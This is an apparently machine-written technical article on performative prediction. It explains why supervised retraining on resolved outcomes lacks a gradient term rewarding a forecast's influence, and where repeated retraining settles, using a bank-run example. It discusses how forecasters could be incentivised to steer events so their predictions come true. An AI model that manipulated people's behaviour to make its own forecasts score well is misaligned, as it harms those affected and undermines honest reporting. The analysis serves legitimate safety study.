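# Why supervised retraining on resolved outcomes has no direct term rewarding a prediction's influence

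## Forecasts that affect the events they are later scored on

A forecasting model assigns probabilities to future events, such as a 70% chance that a bill passes, and its developers can later retrain it on the outcomes. This resembles training a model to recognise images, except that people may act on a published forecast and change the event, while an image model's output doesn't change what a photograph shows. When a forecast does change an event, the model learns from an outcome that it helped to produce.

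Supervised learning, the most common way of training on resolved outcomes, treats every outcome as a fixed label. The calculation that adjusts the model therefore contains no term for the forecast's effect on the outcome. The labels still reflect that effect, though, and a model that developers retrain many times may settle on forecasts that come true partly because it made them.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any economic forecast with authority and reach would alter the economy it described, and concluded that economic forecasting could not work by statistics and theory alone. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) trace the debate from there in *Performative Prediction*, and call a prediction's causal influence on its target "performativity". They also take from two later economists, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, a distinction between private predictions, which don't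 influence their targets, and public ones, which can.

### From publication to weight update

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the prediction when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Suppose the newspaper prints on a Monday that the probability of a run before the end of the month is 0.7.

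Printing a forecast does not by itself change the outcome. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, set out the conditions for it to do so: someone must find the forecast credible, someone must act on it, and the outcome must be sensitive to that action. Depositors who believe the newspaper's forecast and queue to withdraw their money meet all of these conditions, because a bank that pays out enough deposits at once runs short of cash. A reader who believes the forecast but banks elsewhere has no effect.

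The question resolves at the end of the month. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) separates the question date, after which the model may use no further information, from the resolution date, when the outcome becomes known. The resolved outcome y is 1 if the run happened and 0 if it did not. The developers store y with the information the model had on Monday, and that pair is the training example. It does not include what depositors would have done if the newspaper had printed 0.2.

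The developers then update the model's weights, the many adjustable numbers that its behaviour depends on. They feed Monday's information back into the model, compare the resulting forecast p with the stored y, and adjust the weights so that similar information will produce a forecast closer to y. The newspaper prints the revised model's next forecast, and the cycle repeats.

### Scores, losses and gradients

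A loss measures how far a forecast is from y. It grows as the forecast gets worse, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. For yes-or-no events, a common choice is the Brier score, (p − y)². A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its negative is the log loss, which for a forecast of 0.7 is 0.36 if the event happens and 1.20 if it doesn't. The log loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does. A forecast of 0.99 for an event that doesn't happen gets a log loss of 4.61 but a Brier score of only 0.98. Averaged over many outcomes, the log loss is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

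To reduce a loss, the training procedure uses the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to whatever the procedure can adjust, to determine which way to move. For a forecast of p = 0.7 on an event that happened, the slope of the Brier score is −0.6, so raising the forecast by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.006. The learning rate scales the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, the forecast rises by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, to 0.76, and the loss falls from 0.09 to about 0.058. In a real model, the step changes the weights, which changes the forecast, but the slope with respect to the forecast is the part that matters here.

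A single outcome is a crude target, since an event correctly forecast at 0.7 should still fail to happen three times in ten. Training on single outcomes is reasonable because the Brier and log scores are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes. Suppose the true probability is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected Brier loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while reporting either 0.9 or 0.5 raises it to 0.25. Absolute error, the distance between p and y, is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected loss is 0.42 for reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 for reporting 1.0, so it rewards forecasters for overstating.

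The arithmetic used a fixed probability of 0.7, whatever the forecaster reported. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when the probability depends on the forecaster's report, the report with the best expected score is, in general, no longer accurate.

### The response function

To describe that movement, let the response function f(p) be the true probability of the event once the forecast p is public. If nobody reads the forecast or cares about it, f(p) is the same for every p. Influence is self-fulfilling where f rises with p. In Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's example, a platform predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. Influence is self-defeating where f falls as p rises. For example, drivers who hear that a road is clear switch to it and fill it up.

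A forecast p is accurate, counting its own effect, when f(p) = p. Such a value is called a fixed point of f, or a self-confirming forecast. Morgenstern in effect doubted that a forecaster could find one. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered him in 1954 by showing that at least one exists whenever f is continuous. Because f(p) is a probability, f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so a continuous f must equal p at some point from 0 to 1.

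How many crossings there are depends on the direction of influence. A falling f has exactly one. If the chance of a traffic jam is 0.8 − 0.5p, to take an invented case, a forecast of 0.8 brings the chance down to 0.4, a forecast of 0.2 leaves it at 0.7, and only a forecast of about 0.53 turns out right. A rising f can have several. For the bank, Oesterheld and colleagues choose

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

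The product in brackets vanishes at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and those are the fixed points. Elsewhere the forecast misses by a little:

| Published forecast p | True probability of a run f(p) | Difference f(p) − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.081 | +0.081 |
| 0.1 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 | −0.054 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | −0.024 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | +0.018 |
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.946 | −0.054 |

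The influence in this example is strong and almost entirely self-fulfilling (f dips by about 0.0001 very close to p = 0, which is too little to matter). The bank has the same balance sheet in every row, yet the newspaper would be equally right to print 0.1 or 0.9. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either forecast, even though the month would go very differently for depositors.

The direction of influence also affects whether anyone notices a bad forecaster. King and Mertens give the example of police captains who receive daily software predictions of crime hotspots. Because of a bug, the predicted locations are essentially random. One captain sends extra patrols to the hotspots, where the additional officers record more crime, so the predictions seem to come true. A second rotates officers through the hotspots without changing how heavily anyone patrols them, and finds after a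 month that the predictions were worthless. A third sends officers away from the hotspots, so fewer crimes are recorded there, and she also sees that something is wrong. Only the first captain gets no sign that the predictions are wrong, which King and Mertens call errors without error signals. If the data scientists then add the first captain's crime figures to the model's training data, King and Mertens call the result an outcome feedback loop.

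The first captain's patrols changed how much crime the police recorded, whether or not they changed how much took place. This distinction makes little difference to retraining, because the model learns from the recorded label. In cases like hers, f has to stand for the probability that the record shows the event.

### Which events a forecast can have influenced

Much of the training that developers do on resolved events carries no risk of this kind, because a model cannot have influenced an event that ended before the model existed. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 5,120 questions about events whose outcomes were already known, while hiding from it all news published after each question's date. On a separate set of 293 questions written by people, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179. The paper describes real-world outcomes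 as independent of the model, which is correct for its training set because the events had already ended when the model produced its probabilities. The response function was therefore flat, and there was no influence for the update to leave out. The paper states that it did not evaluate feedback loops in deployment.

The assumption fails once an earlier version of the model has published forecasts about events whose outcomes later serve as labels. Retraining here means fitting a model to outcomes gathered while a previous version was in use.

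Developers have a practical reason to move towards such recent events, because new ones keep occurring. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) explains that once an event resolves, the answer can be found on the web, and a model that can look the answer up does not learn to predict. The paper therefore separates search from prediction. Its forecaster improves over several rounds, each using a new batch of recently resolved events. *FutureWorld* (2026) goes further, with a daily training cycle. Its system generates about 2,000 questions a day, records the model's predictions, waits for the outcomes and uses the resulting rewards to update the weights. This kind of training has one advantage over training on old questions, which is that the answers cannot leak because they do not exist when the model makes its predictions. But its labels come from the period in which the model's forecasts could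 have affected the outcomes.

The worry about influence applies to forecasts that people read, believe and use. A forecast that never leaves the training server is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense, so it does not influence the event, however recent the event is.

*FutureWorld* and Turtel and colleagues both use reinforcement learning rather than supervised training. According to *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, supervised training fits the model's output to labelled targets, while reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of outputs that the model samples. The two methods can use the same resolved events and the same scoring rule, but may still differ in how they treat the model's influence on those events.

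### Why people may act on these forecasts

Until recently, people had little reason to act on an AI forecast. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared a team of AI forecasters with a team of human professionals since 2024. Its head-to-head score for an event that happens is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability to the professionals'. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team trailed by 20 points per question, meaning it put about 18% less probability on what happened. By spring 2026 the gap was 1.25 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap of 0.26 points, which is about a quarter of one percent less probability and far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals, scored individually, still beat every AI entrant. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely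 reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a benchmark that compares AI systems with exceptionally good human forecasters.

In the spring contest, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI entrants and also hid the AI forecasts, so the comparison measured skill at private prediction. The results give the public grounds for belief, which is the first condition on King and Mertens's list. A forecaster with a good record is likely to have a steeper response function than one whom everybody ignores. Lee and colleagues expect AI forecasts to feed into trading systems, among other uses, and already count self-fulfilling predictions among the problems to solve.

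Suppose readers have come to trust the newspaper's AI, and its developers retrain it every month on whether the bank suffered a run. Does a single update reward an accurate forecast, or one that moved depositors in a convenient direction? After many months of updates, does the printed probability end up at 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, or no particular value?

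## What one supervised update contains and what it leaves out

If the newspaper printed a forecast of 0.7 and the bank then suffered a run, the supervised update raises the forecast because 0.7 is less than 1. The step is the same size whether the forecast caused the run or nobody read it. A few lines of calculus show why, and what an update would have to add to credit the forecast for its effect.

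### The gradient that the update uses

Differentiating the Brier loss (p − y)² with respect to p, while holding y fixed, gives the supervised gradient:

2(p − y)

For p = 0.7 this is −0.6 after a run, which raises the forecast, and +1.4 after a quiet month, which lowers it. Once p is public, a run happens with probability f(p), so over many such months the gradient averages

f(p) × 2(p − 1) + (1 − f(p)) × 2p = 2(p − f(p)).

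Influence enters this average through f(p), because the printed prediction affects how often the label is 1. The average does not contain f′(p), the slope of the response function, which measures how much the chance of a run would change if the newspaper printed a slightly different number.

Imagine two banks that each have a 0.718 chance of a run when the newspaper prints a forecast of 0.7. Depositors at the first bank react to every change in the forecast, while depositors at the second never read the newspaper, so the second bank's response function is flat. On average, the developers would record the same mix of outcomes at both banks and make the same update.

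### The gradient of the full expected loss

A developer who wanted the lowest possible Brier loss, by whatever means, would differentiate the expected loss with the forecast's effect included:

J(p) = f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(p))p²

Here p appears both in the squared errors and in the probabilities that weight them. The product rule gives terms for each:

J′(p) = −2f(p)(1 − p) + 2(1 − f(p))p + f′(p)(1 − p)² − f′(p)p²

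The first two terms simplify to 2(p − f(p)), which is the average supervised gradient. The last two simplify to f′(p)(1 − 2p), so

J′(p) = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p).

The second part is the influence term. It multiplies how fast a higher forecast raises the probability of the event by how much larger the forecaster's loss is if the event happens than if it doesn't. For forecasts above 0.5, the loss is smaller if the event happens. If influence is self-fulfilling, the term therefore pushes forecasts away from 0.5, because an extreme forecast that comes true has a small loss.

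Self-defeating influence instead pushes forecasts towards 0.5. In the earlier traffic example, where the chance of a jam is 0.8 − 0.5p, the slope is −0.5. At a forecast of 0.8, the influence term is −0.5 × −0.6 = +0.3, which would lower the forecast. At a forecast of 0.5, both outcomes give the same loss, so the term is zero however strong the influence.

The same split holds for models far more complicated than a single probability. Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, traces the difficulty to the fact that a model's parameters appear twice, in the loss and in the distribution of the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced performative prediction to machine learning, separate the two appearances by defining a loss that takes two models: the one people reacted to and the one under evaluation. For the newspaper, let q be the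 forecast it printed and p the forecast that the developers now score:

L(p, q) = f(q)(1 − p)² + (1 − f(q))p²

A supervised update changes p but holds q fixed, because the month is over and the depositors have already reacted. The full derivative accounts for changes in both. In *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021) write the full gradient as the sum of two terms, one for each change. Repeated gradient descent, a standard model of retraining, uses only the term for p. The pseudocode in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) computes the two terms on separate lines, labelled non-performative and performative.

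Whether the omission is a fault depends on the task. *Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a seller who sets profit margins to maximize profit, which is margin times sales. With sales held fixed, a higher margin always brings more profit. The seller needs the second term because an update without it keeps raising prices as long as anything sells, however many customers leave. For the newspaper's AI, the same term would reward predictions for influencing depositors.

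### The log loss

For any loss on a yes-or-no event, the influence term is f′(p) multiplied by the loss if the event happens minus the loss if it doesn't. The log loss is −log p in the first case and −log(1 − p) in the second. The expected loss is therefore

−f(p) log p − (1 − f(p)) log(1 − p),

and its derivative is

(p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) log((1 − p)/p).

The first part is again the average supervised gradient, and the second is the influence term. Each has the same sign as its counterpart for the Brier loss, but the sizes differ when p is near 0 or 1. In the influence term, the Brier factor (1 − 2p) never exceeds 1 in size, while the log-loss factor log((1 − p)/p) grows without limit. At p = 0.99 the factors are −0.98 and −4.6. An update that included influence would therefore push nearly certain forecasts much harder under the log loss than under the Brier loss.

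Oesterheld and colleagues prove a general version of the supervised part. For a differentiable proper scoring rule, the average supervised gradient is p − f(p) multiplied by a factor that depends on the rule and on p but not on the slope of f. The factor is 2 for the Brier loss and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log loss. (They maximise scores where developers usually minimise losses, so their formula has the opposite sign.)

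### From the forecast to the weights

Training changes a neural network's forecast by adjusting its weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for a weight w is the gradient for the forecast multiplied by ∂p/∂w, the rate at which the forecast changes as that weight changes:

supervised: 2(p − f(p)) × ∂p/∂w

full: [2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)] × ∂p/∂w

For a single question, the updates with and without the influence term both multiply the same list of derivatives ∂p/∂w, one for each weight, by a number. Leaving out the term changes how far the weights move, and sometimes reverses them, but they still move along the same line. In a batch, each question has its own response function and its own list of ∂p/∂w, so leaving out the term can make the combined step move the weights along a different line.

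Many networks produce a probability by passing a raw score z through the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1. Its derivative, ∂p/∂z = p(1 − p), cancels the denominator in the log-loss gradient. The gradient with respect to z is therefore p − y, the forecast minus the outcome, and its average is p − f(p). For the bank at p = 0.7, that average is −0.018. The influence term, multiplied by the same factor p(1 − p), would be −0.199.

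### The bank run in numbers

The slope of the bank's response function is

f′(p) = 1 − 1.5[(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.9) + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)].

At p = 0.7 this comes to 1.12, so printing a forecast 0.01 higher raises the probability of a run by about 0.011. With the Brier loss, the gradients at several forecasts are:

| Forecast p | f(p) | f′(p) | Average supervised gradient | Influence term | Full gradient |
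|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.246 | 1.000 | +0.108 | +0.400 | +0.508 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 | 1.240 | +0.048 | 0 | +0.048 |
| 0.55 | 0.538 | 1.244 | +0.024 | −0.124 | −0.101 |
| 0.6 | 0.600 | 1.225 | 0 | −0.245 | −0.245 |
| 0.7 | 0.718 | 1.120 | −0.036 | −0.448 | −0.484 |

At a forecast of 0.7, both parts of the gradient are negative, so both would raise the forecast, but the influence term is about twelve times as large. The supervised gradient is small because the forecast was only 0.018 too low. The influence term is large because the forecaster's loss is 0.09 in a month with a run and 0.49 in a month without one, and a higher forecast makes a run more likely. With a learning rate of 0.1, the average supervised step raises the forecast to 0.704, and a step using the full gradient raises it to 0.748.

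At a forecast of 0.55, the supervised gradient and the influence term have opposite signs. The true probability is 0.538, so the forecast is slightly too high, and the average supervised step lowers it to about 0.548. A step along the full gradient would raise it to 0.560, because above 0.5 the expected loss falls as runs become more common. The signs are also opposite under the log loss, where the supervised gradient is +0.048 and the influence term is −0.250. At 0.6, a fixed point, the average supervised gradient is zero but the influence term is negative, so a higher forecast would still lower the expected loss.

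The gradient of −0.036 is an average over months. At a forecast of 0.7, the gradient is −0.6 after a run and +1.4 after a quiet month, and these nearly cancel when weighted by how often each occurs. The standard deviation is about 0.9, so the developers would need roughly 625 months at the same forecast before the standard error of their average fell to 0.036. At 0.55, a single update can also move the forecast in the opposite direction from the average update, since the forecast rises after every run. It rises because the label was 1, and it would rise just as far if the forecast had played no part in causing the run.

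### Why the software leaves the term out

The influence term is left out by default. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, calculates gradients by working backwards through a graph of the operations that produced the loss. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the library records an operation in this graph only if at least one of its inputs requires a gradient. The weights require gradients, so the graph contains every step from the weights to p and from p to the loss. The program reads the label y from a file as a 0 or 1, so the graph contains no steps leading to y.

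The printed forecast affected y through the depositors who read it and withdrew cash, but the library recorded none of those steps. *DiCE* (2018), a paper on estimating gradients in programs that involve chance, describes a similar loss of information in an earlier method, which replaces a cost with a fixed value and so removes the dependencies needed to compute later derivatives.

Even a complete record of the month would not supply a term for the forecast's influence. Changing the forecast from 0.70 to 0.71 changes the chance of a run, but in nearly every month the outcome would be the same either way. The derivative of a single outcome with respect to the forecast is therefore zero almost everywhere. The influence appears only in the probability of a run, f(p), which nobody observes directly.

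### Stop-gradients, and the order of averaging and differentiating

The libraries provide an operation, usually called stop-gradient, for deliberately cutting a path in the graph. In JAX, another such library, the operation returns its input unchanged but treats it as a constant when calculating derivatives. In the library's own example, squaring 3 gives 9 with or without the operation, but the gradient is 6 without it and 0 with it. *Storchastic* (2021) writes the operator as ⊥ and defines the derivative of ⊥(x) as zero.

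Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, use this operator to describe forecasters that learn from outcomes they affect. For the newspaper, the supervised update is on average a step of gradient descent on

⊥f(p)(1 − p)² + (1 − ⊥f(p))p².

This expression has the same value as J(p) at every forecast. At p = 0.7 both equal 0.203, but the slope is −0.036 with the stop-gradient and −0.484 without it. The average loss at 0.7 is therefore not enough to tell which slope the training program is using.

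The operator is an instruction about how to differentiate. As Treutlein and Hudson point out, it is not a mathematical function, because no function returns its input unchanged and has zero slope everywhere. *Differentiable Particle Filtering without Modifying the Forward Pass* (2021) gives rules for manipulating expressions that contain the operator but leaves their integrals undefined. That gap could matter for forecasts of continuous quantities, whose averages are integrals. It doesn't matter for a yes-or-no event, because the average is a sum of two terms.

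Treutlein and Hudson also stress the order of averaging and differentiating. Developers who train on recorded outcomes differentiate the loss for each outcome first and average afterwards. Writing E for the average over the outcomes that a public forecast of p produces, the two orders give:

derivative inside the average: E[d/dp (p − y)²] = 2(p − f(p))

derivative outside the average: d/dp E[(p − y)²] = 2(p − f(p)) + f′(p)(1 − 2p)

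If f is flat, taking the derivative inside or outside the average gives the same result, so a developer training an image model can use either. If f has a slope, a derivative taken outside the average also acts on the probabilities inside it, which produces the influence term. Treutlein and Hudson show that the expected gradient from one outcome per forecast already equals the stop-gradient version, in which the derivative is taken inside the average. A larger batch makes the estimate less noisy but doesn't add the influence term.

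Their post also considers an AI that has a stop-gradient in its own reasoning. Such an AI would match its forecast to its beliefs about the world without trying to change the world through the forecast. The result about one update doesn't depend on how the AI reasons or what it believes, because it concerns the arithmetic applied to the weights.

Reinforcement learning has long used similar updates. In temporal difference learning, a model learns to predict future reward, and its target includes its own estimate for the next moment. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* gives an example of one step with three weights. Differentiating through both the target and the estimate gives proposed changes of −1.2, +1.2 and −1.2. With a stop-gradient on the target, the changes are +1.2, +2.4 and −1.2, so the first weight moves in the opposite direction, as the newspaper's forecast does at 0.55.

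Course material from McGill University (2022) calls such updates semi-gradient methods, because they account for the weights' effect on the estimate but ignore their effect on the target. In temporal difference learning, the program calculates the target, so the programmer has to insert the stop-gradient. The newspaper's target comes from the outside world, and storing it as a number blocks the gradient in the same way.

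### When the claim holds

Supervised training has no direct term for influence only if developers use a loss that is differentiable with respect to the forecast. If the score is just approval or rejection, for instance, they have to sample forecasts and see which ones score well, and that procedure can reward a forecast for its effects. Treutlein and Hudson mention decoupled approval as a possible remedy. With this method, the system samples the action it takes independently of the action it submits for approval, so the approval does not reward an action for what it caused.

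Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, can supply the missing term if they train on live scores. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes them as directly estimating the gradient of the expected reward, which puts the derivative outside the average. The model draws its forecast at random from a range, the newspaper prints it, and the update makes forecasts that scored well more likely. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.5 in some months and 0.6 in others. The expected Brier loss is 0.25 at 0.5 and 0.24 at 0.6, so the update makes 0.6 more likely. The slope between these two points is −0.1, which almost equals the full gradient at 0.55 and has the opposite sign to the supervised gradient. The developers do not need to know f, because each printed forecast has produced its own outcomes.

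The same algorithms add no influence term when they train on recorded labels. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) analyses a policy-gradient update in which a model samples one of several options and receives a reward based on a fixed label. The expected update is exactly half the negative gradient of the Brier score, so it points in the same direction as the supervised step. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues used the negative Brier score as a reward on 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They call the training online, meaning that the model saw each question once and in date order. The markets had already closed, so its forecasts could not affect them.

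*FutureWorld* trains on events that are still open, but its model makes several forecasts for each question, and the system scores them all against the same outcome. Two forecasts on the same question can earn different rewards only because one is closer to that outcome, so comparing their rewards gives no information about what either forecast would have caused.

Developers could also restore the term by simulating the depositors. If the training program calculated f(p) from the forecast, the library would record that path, and the gradient would include influence unless someone added a stop-gradient. The plug-in methods that Hamaguchi and colleagues describe similarly estimate a model of how the data respond to deployment, then minimise the loss that this model implies. Other methods estimate the response during training. Izzo and colleagues compare the data from successive deployed versions.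 Hamaguchi and colleagues nudge each parameter up and down and deploy every nudged version, which takes 2n + 1 deployments per step for a model with n parameters. Developers would have to add any of these methods deliberately, because ordinary retraining on stored outcomes does not include them.

The claim also covers only the update itself, not a search over training settings that keeps whichever model scored best after deployment, or the effect of a series of updates. Treutlein and Hudson warn that such a search could get round the stop-gradient. The depositors reacted to the forecast the newspaper printed, and further training on that month's outcome cannot change their reaction. If training moves the forecast from 0.70 to 0.71, the gradient still compares 0.71 with an outcome that followed 0.70. The revised forecast can affect events only once the newspaper prints it.

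## Where repeated retraining settles

No single update rewards influence, but after repeated printing and retraining, the forecast settles only at a fixed point, where it matches the outcomes it helps produce. For the bank, the forecast settles near 0.1 if the newspaper's first forecast is below 0.6, and near 0.9 if it is above.

That is the average path, and a single bank's outcomes fluctuate randomly. If the newspaper covered thousands of identical banks and printed the same forecast for all of them each month, these fluctuations would mostly average out, and the share of banks that suffer a run would be very close to f(p).

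### Full refits and small steps

Perdomo and colleagues analyse two versions of retraining. In repeated risk minimisation, developers deploy a model, collect the data that follow, fit a new model with the lowest possible loss on those data, and deploy that one. Suppose the newspaper has printed q. The loss of a new forecast p on that month's outcomes, written L(p, q) earlier, rearranges to

L(p, q) = (p − f(q))² + f(q)(1 − f(q)).

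The last part depends only on q, which the newspaper has already printed, so the developers can reduce only the squared part. They bring it to zero by choosing p = f(q). If pₜ is the forecast in month t, the next forecast is therefore

pₜ₊₁ = f(pₜ).

In repeated gradient descent, developers take one gradient step on each month's outcomes before deploying again. With learning rate η and the Brier loss,

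pₜ₊₁ = pₜ − 2η(pₜ − f(pₜ)).

At η = 0.1, one step moves the forecast a fifth of the way from pₜ to f(pₜ). Developers who take several steps on the same month's outcomes before printing again move it further. Five steps cover about two-thirds of the distance, and enough steps amount to a full refit. Most real retraining falls between one step and a full refit.

Both procedures stop exactly at the fixed points of f, where f(p) = p. There, a full refit returns p and a gradient step has length zero. At any other p, both move the forecast. The limits at 0 and 1 add no other stopping points, because a step from either end can only point inwards.

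A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast has a lower loss on the data that results from publishing it, so a refit would leave it unchanged. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that stable forecasts and fixed points coincide under every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the true probability gets the best expected score), such as the Brier score. With other losses, the two can differ. Under absolute error, which the first section showed to be improper, a refit gives 1 when runs are more likely than not and 0 when they are less likely. A newspaper that started at 0.55 would move to 1 and stay there, although 1 is not a fixed point, because the chance of a run at that forecast is 0.946.

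### Which fixed points attract the forecast

A forecast that starts exactly on a fixed point stays there, but one that starts slightly off it may move closer or further away. Let e be the small distance between the forecast and a fixed point p*. Near p*, the response function is almost a straight line with slope f′(p*), so a full refit turns the distance e into

f′(p*) × e.

The distance shrinks if the slope lies between −1 and 1. A gradient step instead turns e into

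(1 − 2η(1 − f′(p*))) × e.

If the slope is above 1, the multiplier is above 1 and the forecast moves away from p* however small the learning rate. If the slope is below 1, the distance shrinks as long as η is less than 1/(1 − f′(p*)). Small enough gradient steps therefore converge for any slope below 1, including steep negative slopes at which full refits don't converge.

The difference matters for self-defeating forecasts. In the earlier traffic example the slope was −0.5, and full refits from 0.8 give 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.55, approaching 0.533 from alternate sides. Now suppose drivers respond more sharply. A jam is certain if the forecast is below 0.3 and impossible if it is above 0.7, and between those values its probability falls linearly with slope −2.5. The fixed point is 0.5. Full refits from 0.52 give 0.45, 0.625 and 0.19, then alternate between 1 and 0 forever, because each refit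 overcorrects for the last. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 0.3 at each step, so the forecast goes from 0.52 to 0.506 to 0.502.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a version of this for forecasts over any number of outcomes. Their condition for the Brier score is that any small change in the forecast changes the true probabilities by less than the forecast changed. This also rules out steep negative slopes, which are harmless in the one-dimensional calculation if the steps are small.

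### The bank run, month by month

The slope of the bank's response function is 0.4 at a forecast of 0.1, 1.225 at 0.6 and 0.64 at 0.9. Under both procedures, forecasts near 0.1 or 0.9 therefore move towards those values, while forecasts near 0.6 move away from it. A forecast of exactly 0.6 is still called performatively stable because a refit returns 0.6, but after any small error, each refit increases the distance from 0.6 by about 22%.

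The table follows full refits from two starting forecasts.

| Refits so far | Starting at 0.55 | Starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.550 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.538 | 0.660 |
| 2 | 0.523 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.505 | 0.687 |
| 5 | 0.454 | 0.721 |
| 10 | 0.223 | 0.827 |
| 15 | 0.104 | 0.887 |

The two newspapers start with forecasts of 0.55 and 0.65, and both are nearly right. The first is 0.012 too high and the second is 0.010 too low, so in the first month the chance of a run is 0.54 at the first newspaper's banks and 0.66 at the second's. After fifteen refits, those chances are about 0.10 and 0.89, even though the banks are identical and every refit corrected the forecast toward what had just happened.

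As the forecast falls from 0.55, its error grows before it shrinks. The forecast exceeds the true probability by 0.012 at first and by a peak of 0.053 after nine refits, because each refitted forecast changes depositors' behaviour again before anyone can score it. A developer who checked after six months would see growing errors and might well respond by retraining more often, which would bring the bank to 0.1 sooner.

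Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 converges to the same two values as a full refit, but more slowly. From a starting forecast of 0.55, a full refit comes within 0.01 of the final value after 14 months, while single gradient steps take about 70 months. From 0.65, a full refit takes 16 months and single gradient steps take about 80.

Neither procedure compares 0.1 with 0.9. Treutlein and Hudson point out that, in general, the starting forecast and the details of the procedure determine which fixed point a forecaster reaches. They count this as a safety advantage because the forecaster does not choose among fixed points in pursuit of a goal. For the depositors, a small error in the first model, or the data the developers happened to train it on, can determine whether runs become rare or common.

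### From one forecast to a whole model

A real model makes many forecasts at once, and its developers adjust its parameters rather than setting each probability directly. Perdomo and colleagues therefore describe the response with a map from the model's parameters θ to D(θ), the distribution of data that follows when developers deploy the model. Their main theorem has three conditions.

- **Sensitivity.** The data must not change too abruptly with the model. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions that follow may differ by at most ε times that distance. The paper measures the gap between distributions by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one into the other.
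- **Smoothness.** The gradient of the loss must change by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss must curve upwards in every direction of the parameters, with curvature at least γ.

Under these conditions, refitting two different models once leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as before. Later papers write this ratio as ρ. If ρ is below 1, refitting brings any two models closer together, so exactly one model is stable and repeated risk minimisation converges to it from any start. Each refit leaves the distance to the stable model at most ρ times what it was.

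For a single forecast under the Brier loss, β and γ are both 2, and ε is the largest absolute slope of f. The theorem then requires the slope to stay between −1 and 1 at every forecast, whereas the earlier calculation needed this only at the fixed point. This stronger requirement guarantees a single fixed point. The bank example fails it because its slope reaches 1.245, which allows it to have three fixed points. The traffic example, with ρ = 0.5, meets the requirement.

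The theorem's counterpart for gradient descent requires even weaker influence. With the Brier loss and a learning rate of 0.1, the limit on ε is about 0.385. Gradient descent still converges in the traffic example, where ε exceeds that limit, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that refitting can fail to settle if any one of the three conditions is missing. In one example, the parameter θ lies between −1 and 1, the outcome is εθ, and the loss is a constant times the outcome times θ. This loss is a straight line in θ, so the best refit is always −1 or 1. If θ starts positive, refitting moves it to −1, then 1, then −1, and so on, however weak the influence is. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not guarantee that the newspaper's AI settles if it is a neural network, even when depositors barely respond.

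### A threshold with no stable forecast

People often respond to forecasts by applying a cutoff, and a response with a jump may have no fixed point. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the event is certain if the forecast is below 0.5 and impossible if the forecast is 0.5 or higher. This would happen if a central bank lent emergency cash whenever the newspaper's forecast reached 0.5, and the run always happened without the loan and never with it. Any forecast of 0.5 or more is then too high, and any lower forecast is too low. The 1954 existence proof does not apply because f is not continuous.

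Full refits alternate between 0 and 1 forever. When the newspaper prints 0, a run follows and the refit gives 1. The newspaper then prints 1, the central bank lends, no run follows, and the refit gives 0. Single gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.1 also fail to settle, but they end in a narrower cycle, between about 0.44 and 0.56.

Cutoffs like this are common. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) mention physicians and schools that intervene when a prediction crosses a threshold. They argue that results requiring a smooth response leave out much of medicine and education.

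### Stability for a mixture of models

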